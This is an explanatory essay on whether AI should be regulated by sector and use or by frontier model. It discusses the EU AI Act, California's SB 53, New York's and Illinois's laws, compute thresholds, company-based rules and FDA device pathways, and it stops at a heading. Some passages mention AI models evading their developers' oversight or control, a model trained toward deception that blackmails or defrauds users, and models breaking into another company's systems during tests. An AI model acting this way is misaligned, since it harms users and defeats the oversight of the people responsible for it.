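# Regulating AI by sector and use instead of by frontier model

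## What it means to regulate uses instead of models

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) bases legal duties on the task an AI system is used for, such as diagnosing a patient, refusing a loan or screening job applications. Sector regulators, the public bodies that already have legal powers over one field, do most of the enforcement. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices. Frontier-model regulation instead places duties on the companies that train the most capable or most expensive AI models, regardless of how customers use them. Several governments now have some rules of each kind, and some supporters of use-based rules think frontier-model regulation is unnecessary or harmful.

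People tend to use one name for laws that regulate AI uses and laws that regulate AI models. American state legislators introduced over 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to the legal scholars Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*, who object that the media call them all "AI legislation". They include bills on faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control, which have little in common as legal problems.

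### From developer to user

An AI model is the trained program before anyone builds it into a product. Suppose a company trains a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. It is a general-purpose model because its developer didn't design it for a single job, and it can draft a letter, summarise a blood test or write computer code. A software firm pays for access to the model and builds a tool for emergency departments around it, adding a screen for nurses, a link to patient records and filters that block certain answers. The finished product is an AI system. The hospital that buys the tool and puts it into use is the deployer, and the nurse who works with it is the user. Policy writers call the developer's end of this chain upstream and the nurse's end downstream.

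Curl and Rozenshtein describe a longer chain of seven links: chip makers, cloud-computing companies, data suppliers, model developers, the firms that make or run products, online platforms and end users. One company can fill several of these roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and offers the Gemini assistant. Curl and Rozenshtein therefore want lawmakers to target the role a company plays in causing a harm, whatever its corporate structure.

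Until recently, regulating an AI model and regulating its use amounted to much the same thing. A program that predicted whether borrowers would default did nothing else, and the developer often built it together with the bank that wanted it. Both knew the use from the start, so a rule on the program was in practice a rule on lending. General-purpose models made these separate choices, as Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. The developer of such a model cannot foresee most of what customers will do with it. New kinds of company also operate between the developer and the final user. Some adapt the model with further training on their own data (fine-tuning), and others build it into products. Nobody can then cleanly separate the original model from the alterations to see whose work caused a fault.

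### Four places to attach a rule

A rule can attach to the chain at four points:

- The model. A duty arises from some property of the trained program, usually the amount of computation that went into training it. Lawyers call the cut-off a compute threshold.
- The company. A duty arises because of the kind of firm it is, for example one with revenue above a set figure, and the duty can then reach all of the firm's models and practices. The usual name for this is entity-based regulation.
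- The system. A duty arises from a product's design or stated purpose. Makers of medical devices must report injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, and a Texas law bars online services from opening accounts for minors without a parent's consent.
- The use. A duty arises from what a particular party does. Several American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition, a rule that binds the police whichever company's software they had in mind.

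Supporters of "use-based" regulation usually mean regulating a system together with its use, because the two are hard to separate. Medical-device law, for example, applies to a product largely because of its intended use, meaning the purpose its maker claims for it. The dispute is about rules that apply to the model or the company, and existing frontier laws combine both kinds of rule.

### What the frontier-model rules require

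The European Union's AI Act is a horizontal law, one that covers AI in every sector, and it has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires every provider of such a model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own legal duties. Providers that release a model's inner workings under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

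The European Commission's text of *Article 51* sets the test for systemic risk. A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model itself, with or without an alert from a panel of scientists. *Article 55* also requires the provider to test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against intruders. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the provider must also notify the Commission. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according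 to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, has two tiers and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold (*California SB 53*, 2025, AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model that includes its intended uses and any restrictions on them. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

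The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines this risk narrowly, as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Large developers must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

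SB 53 does not set a level of danger at which a developer must hold back a model. Each large developer sets its own thresholds, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company breaks its own framework, misses a required report or misleads the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the law's $500 million threshold and far less for the biggest developers. The fine is therefore a weak reason to comply, though the law may still be useful for revealing what companies privately know.

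New York moved towards the same design. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shares California's 10^26 definition, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The first version defined large developers by computation. Legislators then replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the sector regulator for banks and insurers, will administer this frontier-model law, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

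Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. It also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law has the usual disclosure and incident-reporting duties, protection for employees who raise concerns, and the $500 million threshold for large developers. It adds an annual audit by an independent third party, beginning in 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini writes that the auditor must see unredacted documents and judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework requirements. That is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. No other AI law in the country requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026), although two members of Congress, one from each party, have circulated a draft federal bill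 that would.

The future of the state laws is uncertain. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

In early 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers had tied their compute thresholds to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, just as companies were finding gains elsewhere, for example by letting models reason for longer before answering. California partly addressed this by also counting the computation used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through feedback on its attempts. But it doesn't count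 the computation a model uses to answer questions. The Commission and, from 2027, a California agency are responsible for reviewing the definitions as the technology changes.

### One model, three uses

Suppose the language model from the emergency department exceeds both of California's thresholds, and two other customers have built on it. A publisher uses it to correct spelling, and a bank uses it to help decide who gets a loan.

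The developer's duties under SB 53 are the same for all three customers. It writes one framework, publishes one report with the model and sends its incident reports to one office, and this would not change if every customer were a publisher. The triage tool might rate a heart attack as indigestion, and the patient might go home and die. The bank's system might turn down thousands of qualified applicants from one ethnic group. Neither event would come close to meeting the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, because the legislature had other harms in mind.

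Rules on use treat the three cases differently. Spelling correction carries no special duty, which seems right. The bank must follow lending law. *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation* (Diallo, 2023) describes how the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2023 to lenders that use algorithms. They had to make sure their models did not discriminate and give rejected applicants a detailed explanation. The lender bears that duty, and would bear it even if it used a crude scoring formula that a clerk could work out by hand. The hospital must protect patient records under health-privacy law, and the triage tool may need a medical regulator's permission, depending on what its maker claims for it.

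If the next version of the model breaks into another company's computers while the developer is testing it in-house, none of the rules in the last paragraph applies, because there is no borrower, patient or publisher. SB 53 at least covers the setting, since it requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

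### Where the idea comes from

According to Wang and colleagues, regulators spent years before ChatGPT applying each field's existing rules to software that screened job applicants, borrowers, tenants and claimants of public benefits. This use-based approach needed defending only once governments began to write rules for models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations for frontier models. Within a month of its signing, Diallo was urging Washington not to let general rules crowd out work on particular uses.

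Arguments for regulating uses became more forceful in 2024. In March, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI Safety is Not a Model Property" that whether an output does harm depends on context. In April, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the programmer Jeremy Howard compared a model's developer to the maker of a web browser or a calculator, who cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. By August, the AI researcher Andrew Ng was attacking a California bill, SB 1047, in *Time* magazine, arguing that lawmakers should regulate applications of a general-purpose technology rather than the technology itself. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. The governor vetoed it, and the next year the legislature passed SB 53, which imposed disclosure duties.

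### "Needed" and "enough"

The term "use-based" covers two different claims. Diallo argues that sector rules are needed. She calls general rules "crucial and necessary" in the same article and asks for use rules beside them. Howard argues that sector rules are enough. He wants governments to regulate high-risk applications, in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, "instead of regulating the development of AI models". Only Howard's claim makes the use-based approach an alternative to frontier-model rules. Someone who agrees with Diallo can also support SB 53, whose duties add to those under other laws. The bank in the example would still answer to lending law, while the developer answered to the attorney general. Caputo describes frontier rules in general as a layer on top of sector rules.

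One serious harm that the developer's duties miss, such as the death in the emergency department, is enough to show that sector rules are needed. Showing that sector rules are sufficient requires finding, for each serious harm, a regulator with both the legal power and the practical means to act. Lawyers call the absence of such a regulator a jurisdictional gap, and a single bad gap disproves the strict claim that sector rules are sufficient.

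Most advocates probably hold a looser form of this view, which concedes some gaps but says that frontier-model rules would do more harm than the gaps do. Howard, for example, worried that if developers of general tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to build them. That worry is fair about liability, but it applies less well to SB 53, which does not make developers pay for what their users do and reserves its heaviest duties for companies that are already big. Critics of the looser view still have to show that a rule on developers would close the gap in question, and how much harm the rule would do.

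Wang and colleagues take a position between Diallo's and Howard's. They would have regulators generally target uses, and would accept a rule triggered by a model's technical properties only as a last resort, on three conditions. Rules on use must be demonstrably impractical for the risk at hand. The risk must be severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself. The rule on models must also do more good than harm. They therefore presume that regulating uses is enough, but evidence can overturn that presumption one risk at a time, and whoever proposes the rule on models bears the burden of proof.

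## The argument for regulating uses, and the replies to it

The belief that rules on use are enough, at least until somebody proves otherwise, rests on an argument that its supporters have made in pieces since 2023. It has five premises:

1. Harm depends on context, so safety is not a property of a model.
2. The measurable properties of models, above all training computation, are poor guides to danger.
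3. Existing regulators already have the legal powers and the expertise.
4. Controls near the point of use still work after a model spreads or leaks.
5. Duties on developers concentrate the market and create single points of failure.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 support relying on rules about use. Premises 2 and 5 are reasons to distrust rules about models, but they don't show whether sector regulators can do the work instead.

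### Harm depends on context

In a phishing attack, a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) break such an attack into steps. The attacker collects personal details from social media, picks targets, writes each of them a persuasive message and exploits the compromised accounts. No single step is malicious. A request to a model for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, because only the attacker's own program joins the steps together. Limits on the model will therefore either block honest work or fail to stop the criminal.

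Fake product reviews raise the same difficulty, since a spammer and a real customer may ask a model for identical help. According to *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, the US Federal Trade Commission has acted against the fake reviews but not against the makers of models.

Accidents depend on context too. The health-software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and it looked accurate in internal tests. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly repeating diagnoses that doctors had already made.

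Safety engineers have long worked on this assumption. They assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, as McDermid, Jia and Habli explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Work on frontier models typically considers dangers that aren't tied to a particular application, such as a model evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb.

The premise is weakest for those last dangers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that training might give a model a tendency to deceive before it has any users. Its later users will have little ability to detect the tendency and may be its victims, for example if the model blackmails or defrauds them. A duty on the user makes no sense in that case. A witness also told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that some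 risks "irreducibly, come from the model", and that nobody can count all the uses of a tool like ChatGPT, let alone regulate them one at a time.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that training models to refuse some requests has reduced harmful and biased outputs and slows down casual wrongdoers, but they doubt that it can be the main defence. To judge a user's intentions, a model would need access to a lot of personal information, and that access would create a new way to steal it.

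They also respond to concerns about misalignment, meaning an AI system acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They argue that organisations try a system out on small tasks before trusting it with large ones. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, the owner would shut it down long before letting it run a factory.

That answer has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal security tests (Homeland Security Newswire, *How Should AI Be Regulated*). The premise still seems right for ordinary skills with criminal applications, such as writing a persuasive email, but it is too strong as a claim about every danger. The more modest reply in Cullen's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) is better. Some safety measures belong at the model and others at the system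 or the place of use, and blanket statements in either direction don't help.

### Computation is a poor guide to danger

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No research showed that models become dangerous at that threshold. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill's supporters mostly saw the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. Critics objected that computation gets cheaper, so the threshold would soon cover ordinary models too. Legislators added the condition that the training computation also cost at least $100 million.

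The threshold began to miss models almost immediately. In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. The threshold also leaves out the computing a model does while reasoning, which is the gap Caputo warned of.

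Training compute can be a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. Suppose a developer trains a small reasoning model with 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the level at which European law presumes systemic risk and 40% of California's threshold. The developer then runs 300 copies in parallel to break into a network and gives each copy hours to think. The system is far more capable than a single copy answering quickly, but the training figure is still 4 × 10^25.

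Even counting the computation used to train a model is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include computation used to produce artificial training data, training runs that crashed and restarted, or experimental techniques that failed. If a model goes on learning after release, perhaps everything it does counts as training. If a covered model helps to discover a more efficient design, a regulator must decide whether its successor, trained with far less computation, is covered too. These questions can be answered, but different states could answer them differently, and a developer could count its computation in a way that keeps it just under the threshold.

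A law could instead apply to models with dangerous abilities, such as a robust tendency to deceive. That would give developers a reason not to test for these abilities, since a company that never found them would never trigger the law. This would be a bad incentive because regulators depend on the companies for most of what they know about them.

Most of the premise is therefore true, but it supports regulating uses less than advocates suppose. Laws routinely rely on proxies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan concede, and how much a bad proxy matters depends on the duty attached to it. Covering a few harmless models does little harm if their developers only have to publish a report, but a great deal if they need a licence. A lawmaker who accepts every criticism of compute thresholds could also keep the duties and choose a different test for developers, such as their spending.

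### Lists of uses are rough too

Rules on use also need triggers, and these can be just as crude. In early 2025, Texas considered HB 1709, a bill that would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that make decisions materially affecting consumers' access to jobs, banking, healthcare and other services. The duties would have applied to developers, distributors and users other than small businesses.

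The bill defined a decision so broadly that it covered minor steps towards a larger one. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company advertising a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. The same might have applied to an employer that used a language model to draft the job description. A court might have rejected these readings, but a cautious company would have had to plan for them. At least a dozen states have considered bills based on the same framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that use-based rules can cost more than model-based ones because they reach many more businesses.

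Narayanan and Kapoor, whom people often cite in favour of use-based rules, share part of this criticism. They warn that it may be a category error to label a whole domain, such as insurance, benefits or hiring, as "high-risk". An insurer may use AI both to refuse claims and to turn scanned forms into text, and the difference in risk between those tasks may be far greater than the difference between insurance and hiring. New tasks will also appear that don't fit the categories.

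They make a similar complaint about laws that recognise only two kinds of decision, fully automated and not. A company may have found a good way to supervise thousands of decisions without a person approving each one. If the law treats that company like one with no supervision, the company has less reason to supervise them.

An *IEEE Spectrum* article of February 2026, "Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use", proposes tiers of use and points at which to enforce them. Tiers can separate scanning a form from refusing a claim, if someone can say in advance which tier a use belongs to. This is often hard with a general-purpose model, and rule-writers who can't foresee the uses will resort to broad wording like that in the Texas bill.

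### Existing regulators have powers and expertise

Most high-risk industries are already heavily regulated, and the rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think people who call AI a "wild west" overlook this. Diallo gives the example of HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, which predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and still governs what AI tools may do with patient records. Regulators can also learn from experience. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, American share prices fell and recovered within minutes, and automated trading probably played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

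A field's regulator knows what a new AI agency would have to learn, such as how nurses respond to the tenth false alarm of a shift. But its powers may come from laws written for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare this to software engineers who keep patching bad code until every change becomes slow and expensive. They argue that Congress never properly regulated the search engines, app stores, cloud services and data brokers on which AI companies depend.

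Their main recent example is from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls, which are designed to keep sensitive goods from foreign countries, to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The restriction ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. According to Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, the order at first covered only non-Americans, but Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone. The government was able to use an existing power, but that power was poorly suited to the case.

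Ramzanali and Lenhart want a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* goes further towards regulating models by calling for a central regulator that would impose stricter requirements on more capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally in competition, to one in charge of everything. If a single agency misjudges a technology, nobody else can correct it. They also want governments to hire more technical experts, which implies that the existing agencies don't have enough. The premise therefore conflates having legal powers with being able to use them. Agencies in many fields have the powers but may lack the staff, data and technical skill to apply them to AI.

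### Controls that survive a leak

Governments can try to limit who obtains powerful AI, an approach known as nonproliferation. Methods include export controls on computer chips, licences to build or release models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor think these limits can't last because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, costs keep falling, and a single theft of a model's parameters would undo the policy.

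Controls further downstream don't depend on where the model came from. An email filter catches a phishing message whoever or whatever wrote it, and a company that sells synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences in the same way whether the buyer consulted a chatbot or a textbook. Narayanan and Kapoor's May 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, and it was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by a few months at most.

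The editorial in Mint agrees that the American lead is a matter of months. It says China's leading models are mostly open-weight, and that one of them, GLM 5.2, already matches the best American models of the previous generation. Even if an American ban were effective, Chinese developers would still have their home market.

A delay of months may still be useful. If a new model is very good at finding security flaws, its developer can give it first to the people who maintain important software, so they have time to fix the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and describe voluntary evaluation before release as a fairly mild measure that could give defenders more time if companies and government did it well. Mint's editorial likewise calls an evaluation period and a staggered release to trusted institutions "a good start".

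How much governments can get done in those months remains in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take years to adopt new tools, but they acknowledge that attackers can avoid that delay, and that attackers had the advantage for a time when worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, first spread across the internet. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are badly defended now.

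They base their optimism on the history of automated bug-finding. Tools called fuzzers, which feed a program many inputs until something breaks, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Fuzzers were free to everyone, but defenders gained more because they had better access to their own systems.

This is probably the strongest of the five premises, and even Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure would be justified if dangerous abilities spread widely. But it supports resilience, a society's capacity to limit and recover from harm, rather than sector regulation. Even perfect regulation of hospital chatbots would do nothing about a stolen model. The regulators of medicine, banking, transport and employment don't run email filters, and most have no authority over firms that sell DNA. Someone must still fund these defences and require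 them.

### Concentration and single points of failure

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay on the website fast.ai, gave an early version of the fifth premise. It argued that if AI did become powerful enough to threaten catastrophe, rules restricting its development could give a few organisations an overwhelming and perhaps irreversible advantage over everyone else. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture-capital firm a16z, makes the more commercial argument that complex rules on building models make it harder for small companies to build them. a16z invests in technology start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the question, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

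Narayanan and Kapoor add the engineering argument that when many products depend on one model, a flaw in it affects them all, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the world's many copies of Microsoft Windows. They also argue that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees have the access needed for deep safety research, and that restrictions encourage people to neglect other defences, which leaves them exposed when the restrictions fail.

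Mint's editorial describes a related danger in holding models back. If regulators delayed the release of several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face all the accumulated advances at once when the models came out.

These points are persuasive against licences but much weaker against disclosure duties like those in SB 53, which fall most heavily on companies that are already big. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high enough spending threshold would reduce regulation's tendency to concentrate the industry, because it exempts small companies.

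The market may concentrate even without regulation, since training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Rules on use can also favour large companies, because a bank with a compliance department can write impact assessments more easily than a lender with twenty staff.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

Narayanan and Kapoor's position overlaps with the use-based one, but theirs is a theory of where control over AI should lie. They rank those who can exercise control from most to least centralised: governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and users. Nonproliferation puts control as high on that list as possible, while resilience usually puts it as low as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulators are right to emphasise use over development, except on transparency.

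They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Broad protection of institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and a fair labour market.
- Groundwork for good policy, including research funding, technical expertise in government and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes AI systems.
- Measures that help whatever happens with AI, such as early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
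- Measures that help if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology but could backfire if it becomes superintelligent. These include open release of models, wide access for defenders and the preference for several regulators.

They hope that people who disagree about the future of AI can agree on the first three groups. They recommend the fourth "cautiously" and want governments to be ready to change course. So their support for several competing regulators, which seems to be the part of their programme that most helps the use-based case, is provisional.

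Their objection to stronger measures is partly about legitimacy. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. A review in the legal journal Jotwell notes that they oppose only what they see as overly aggressive safety laws, such as SB 1047, and that the argument doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

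The May 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which asked whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepted much of their economics, but he thought that AI's dangers emerge in ways its developers can't predict, and that this could justify the government stopping companies from selling products it considers too dangerous.

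In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor define an "extraordinary" intervention by three features: it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes. The more of these features a measure has, the better its justification must be. They rate export controls on chips as modest and a licensing system as severe, and they doubt that a government that began taking such measures would stop. Officials once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

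They concede that resilience, their own proposal, needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for its competence at these. They had seen no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, where both camps agree. A ban on one company's product is much easier to order. Resilience's dependence on many capable agencies is a problem for anyone who relies on the third and fourth premises.

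### Approval before release

The proposal furthest from the use-based view is that developers should need permission. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme, begins with a drug disaster in 1937. An American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and sold it mainly for children with sore throats. It contained a poison found in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug.

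The proposed scheme borrows mainly from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a large compute threshold applies for authorisation. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. While training proceeds under monitoring, the regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
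3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document that states the conditions of release and the developer's continuing duties.

The scheme has an advantage over rules on use because it starts before training, so it could address dangers that arise before a model has any customers, such as theft of the model. The report acknowledges several difficulties, including companies using unapproved models internally, the lack of reliable tests, slower innovation and the weakness of the compute threshold. The hardest is setting the requirements, because nobody yet knows what a model would have to demonstrate to be ready for release.

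An aircraft has one job, and its regulator knows roughly how high and in what weather it will fly. Drug and device approvals also attach to a stated purpose, so these precedents are use-based regulation with approval required in advance. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, and an article in Fortune (2026) argues that no certificate could cover all its possible tasks, settings and tools, some of which don't exist yet. The article prefers continuous evaluation in real conditions, modelled on how society regulates consequential human activities such as driving and practising medicine.

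### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject both models and uses as the main basis for frontier rules, and propose regulating companies instead. Their example law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They don't specify the duties, which could range from disclosure to permanent inspection like that of nuclear power plants, and they may disagree about the right level.

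They draw the idea from finance. Once a drug has left the factory, little that its maker does can make it more dangerous. A bank's safe product can become risky overnight because a process inside the bank has failed. They think AI developers resemble the bank, and give examples of dangers that a rule on models would miss:

- A developer guards a powerful training method badly, and a foreign government steals it.
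- An employee sabotages the company's internal safety systems.
- A developer quietly abolishes the committee that was supposed to prevent such things.
- Two models, each fairly harmless alone, become dangerous when the developer uses them together.

With company rules, regulators also don't need to decide what counts as a "new" model, because no legal consequence depends on it. This matters when developers alter their products every few weeks. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any important new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or selling. It would also report major decisions that fell between those dates.

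A company might split itself up so that each part spends less than the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and that a split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Another worry is that dangerous abilities will spread to companies well behind the frontier. Ball and Ramakrishnan say their approach might then be inadequate, though still necessary, and admit that they have no very good answer for the rest.

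California's law tests both computation and revenue, so it combines model rules with company rules, an approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described as worth considering. But because its upper tier depends on revenue, a laboratory that spent $2 billion on research before selling anything would stay out of that tier. A spending test would cover it.

The company approach does not help the hospital patient with the wrong triage score, and its proponents don't claim that it does. They set aside narrow AI systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules on use may be warranted. They disagree with the use-based view about frontier developers, for whom they think rules on use should not be "the first resort".

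### Where the positions meet

Nearly every side supports disclosure by the largest developers. Narayanan and Kapoor accept it as groundwork for resilience, and Ball and Ramakrishnan treat it as the minimum form of company regulation. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend both more transparency about automated AI research and investment in resilience. They want measures that would have few downsides if the feared risks never materialize, and they rule out any new regulatory apparatus that a small set of companies could use to concentrate power.

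The agreement may not extend to the next round of laws. In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, a critic complained that transparency laws such as SB 53 are a weak response to the catastrophes Anthropic's chief executive himself predicts. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by November 2026 California had announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors of AI laboratories.

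Proposals like these again face the objections that mostly don't apply to SB 53. An official with the power to shut down a model needs a reliable test of danger, which computation doesn't provide. A single decision by that official would also affect every product that other companies had built on the model.

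## Medicine: permission before a product is sold

The case for relying on existing regulators should be strongest in medicine. In the United States, a company generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a medical device of moderate or high risk, including software. The FDA can therefore stop a bad product before it reaches a patient.

### Intended use

The FDA can regulate software only if the software meets the legal definition of a device, which covers products intended to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease. The main evidence of intent is what the maker claims in labels and advertisements. A company could sell a heart-rate program as a fitness aid without FDA regulation, but the same program would be regulated if the company sold it as a way to detect heart disease.

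Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The law excludes software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). It also excludes some software that advises doctors. The emergency-department tool from the earlier example is probably excluded as software for keeping patient records if it only files the nurse's notes, but it is very likely a device if it ranks patients by urgency.

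Because the definition applies to each software function separately, one product can be partly regulated. The company release *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026) describes an FDA-cleared function that helps doctors find and measure lung nodules 4 to 30 millimetres across. The company's wider platform also uses large language models and AI agents to help coordinate care.

Intended use gives regulators a clear test for when a product needs review, but makers can choose their claims to avoid review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the trade publication MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Their makers concentrate on administrative work and wait for clearer rules. General chatbots are also outside the FDA's authority, although many people ask them about their health.

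### Three ways to market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Makers in every class must register with the agency, follow rules on manufacturing quality and report injuries and malfunctions. Most AI devices so far are Class II. The FDA has three main ways of letting a device onto the market:

- 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute, is the usual route for Class II. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate, in its intended use, technology and performance.
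- De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right.
- Premarket approval is for Class III. The maker must supply clinical evidence.

A De Novo decision makes a product a predicate that later products can be compared to. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* explains that later makers can claim equivalence to the first product and use the 510(k) route, which doesn't require a trial that follows new patients forward in time. A third product can then cite the second. Lunde argues that gaps in the evidence pass down these chains, because many of the predicates never had rigorous clinical testing.

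### One breast-cancer tool

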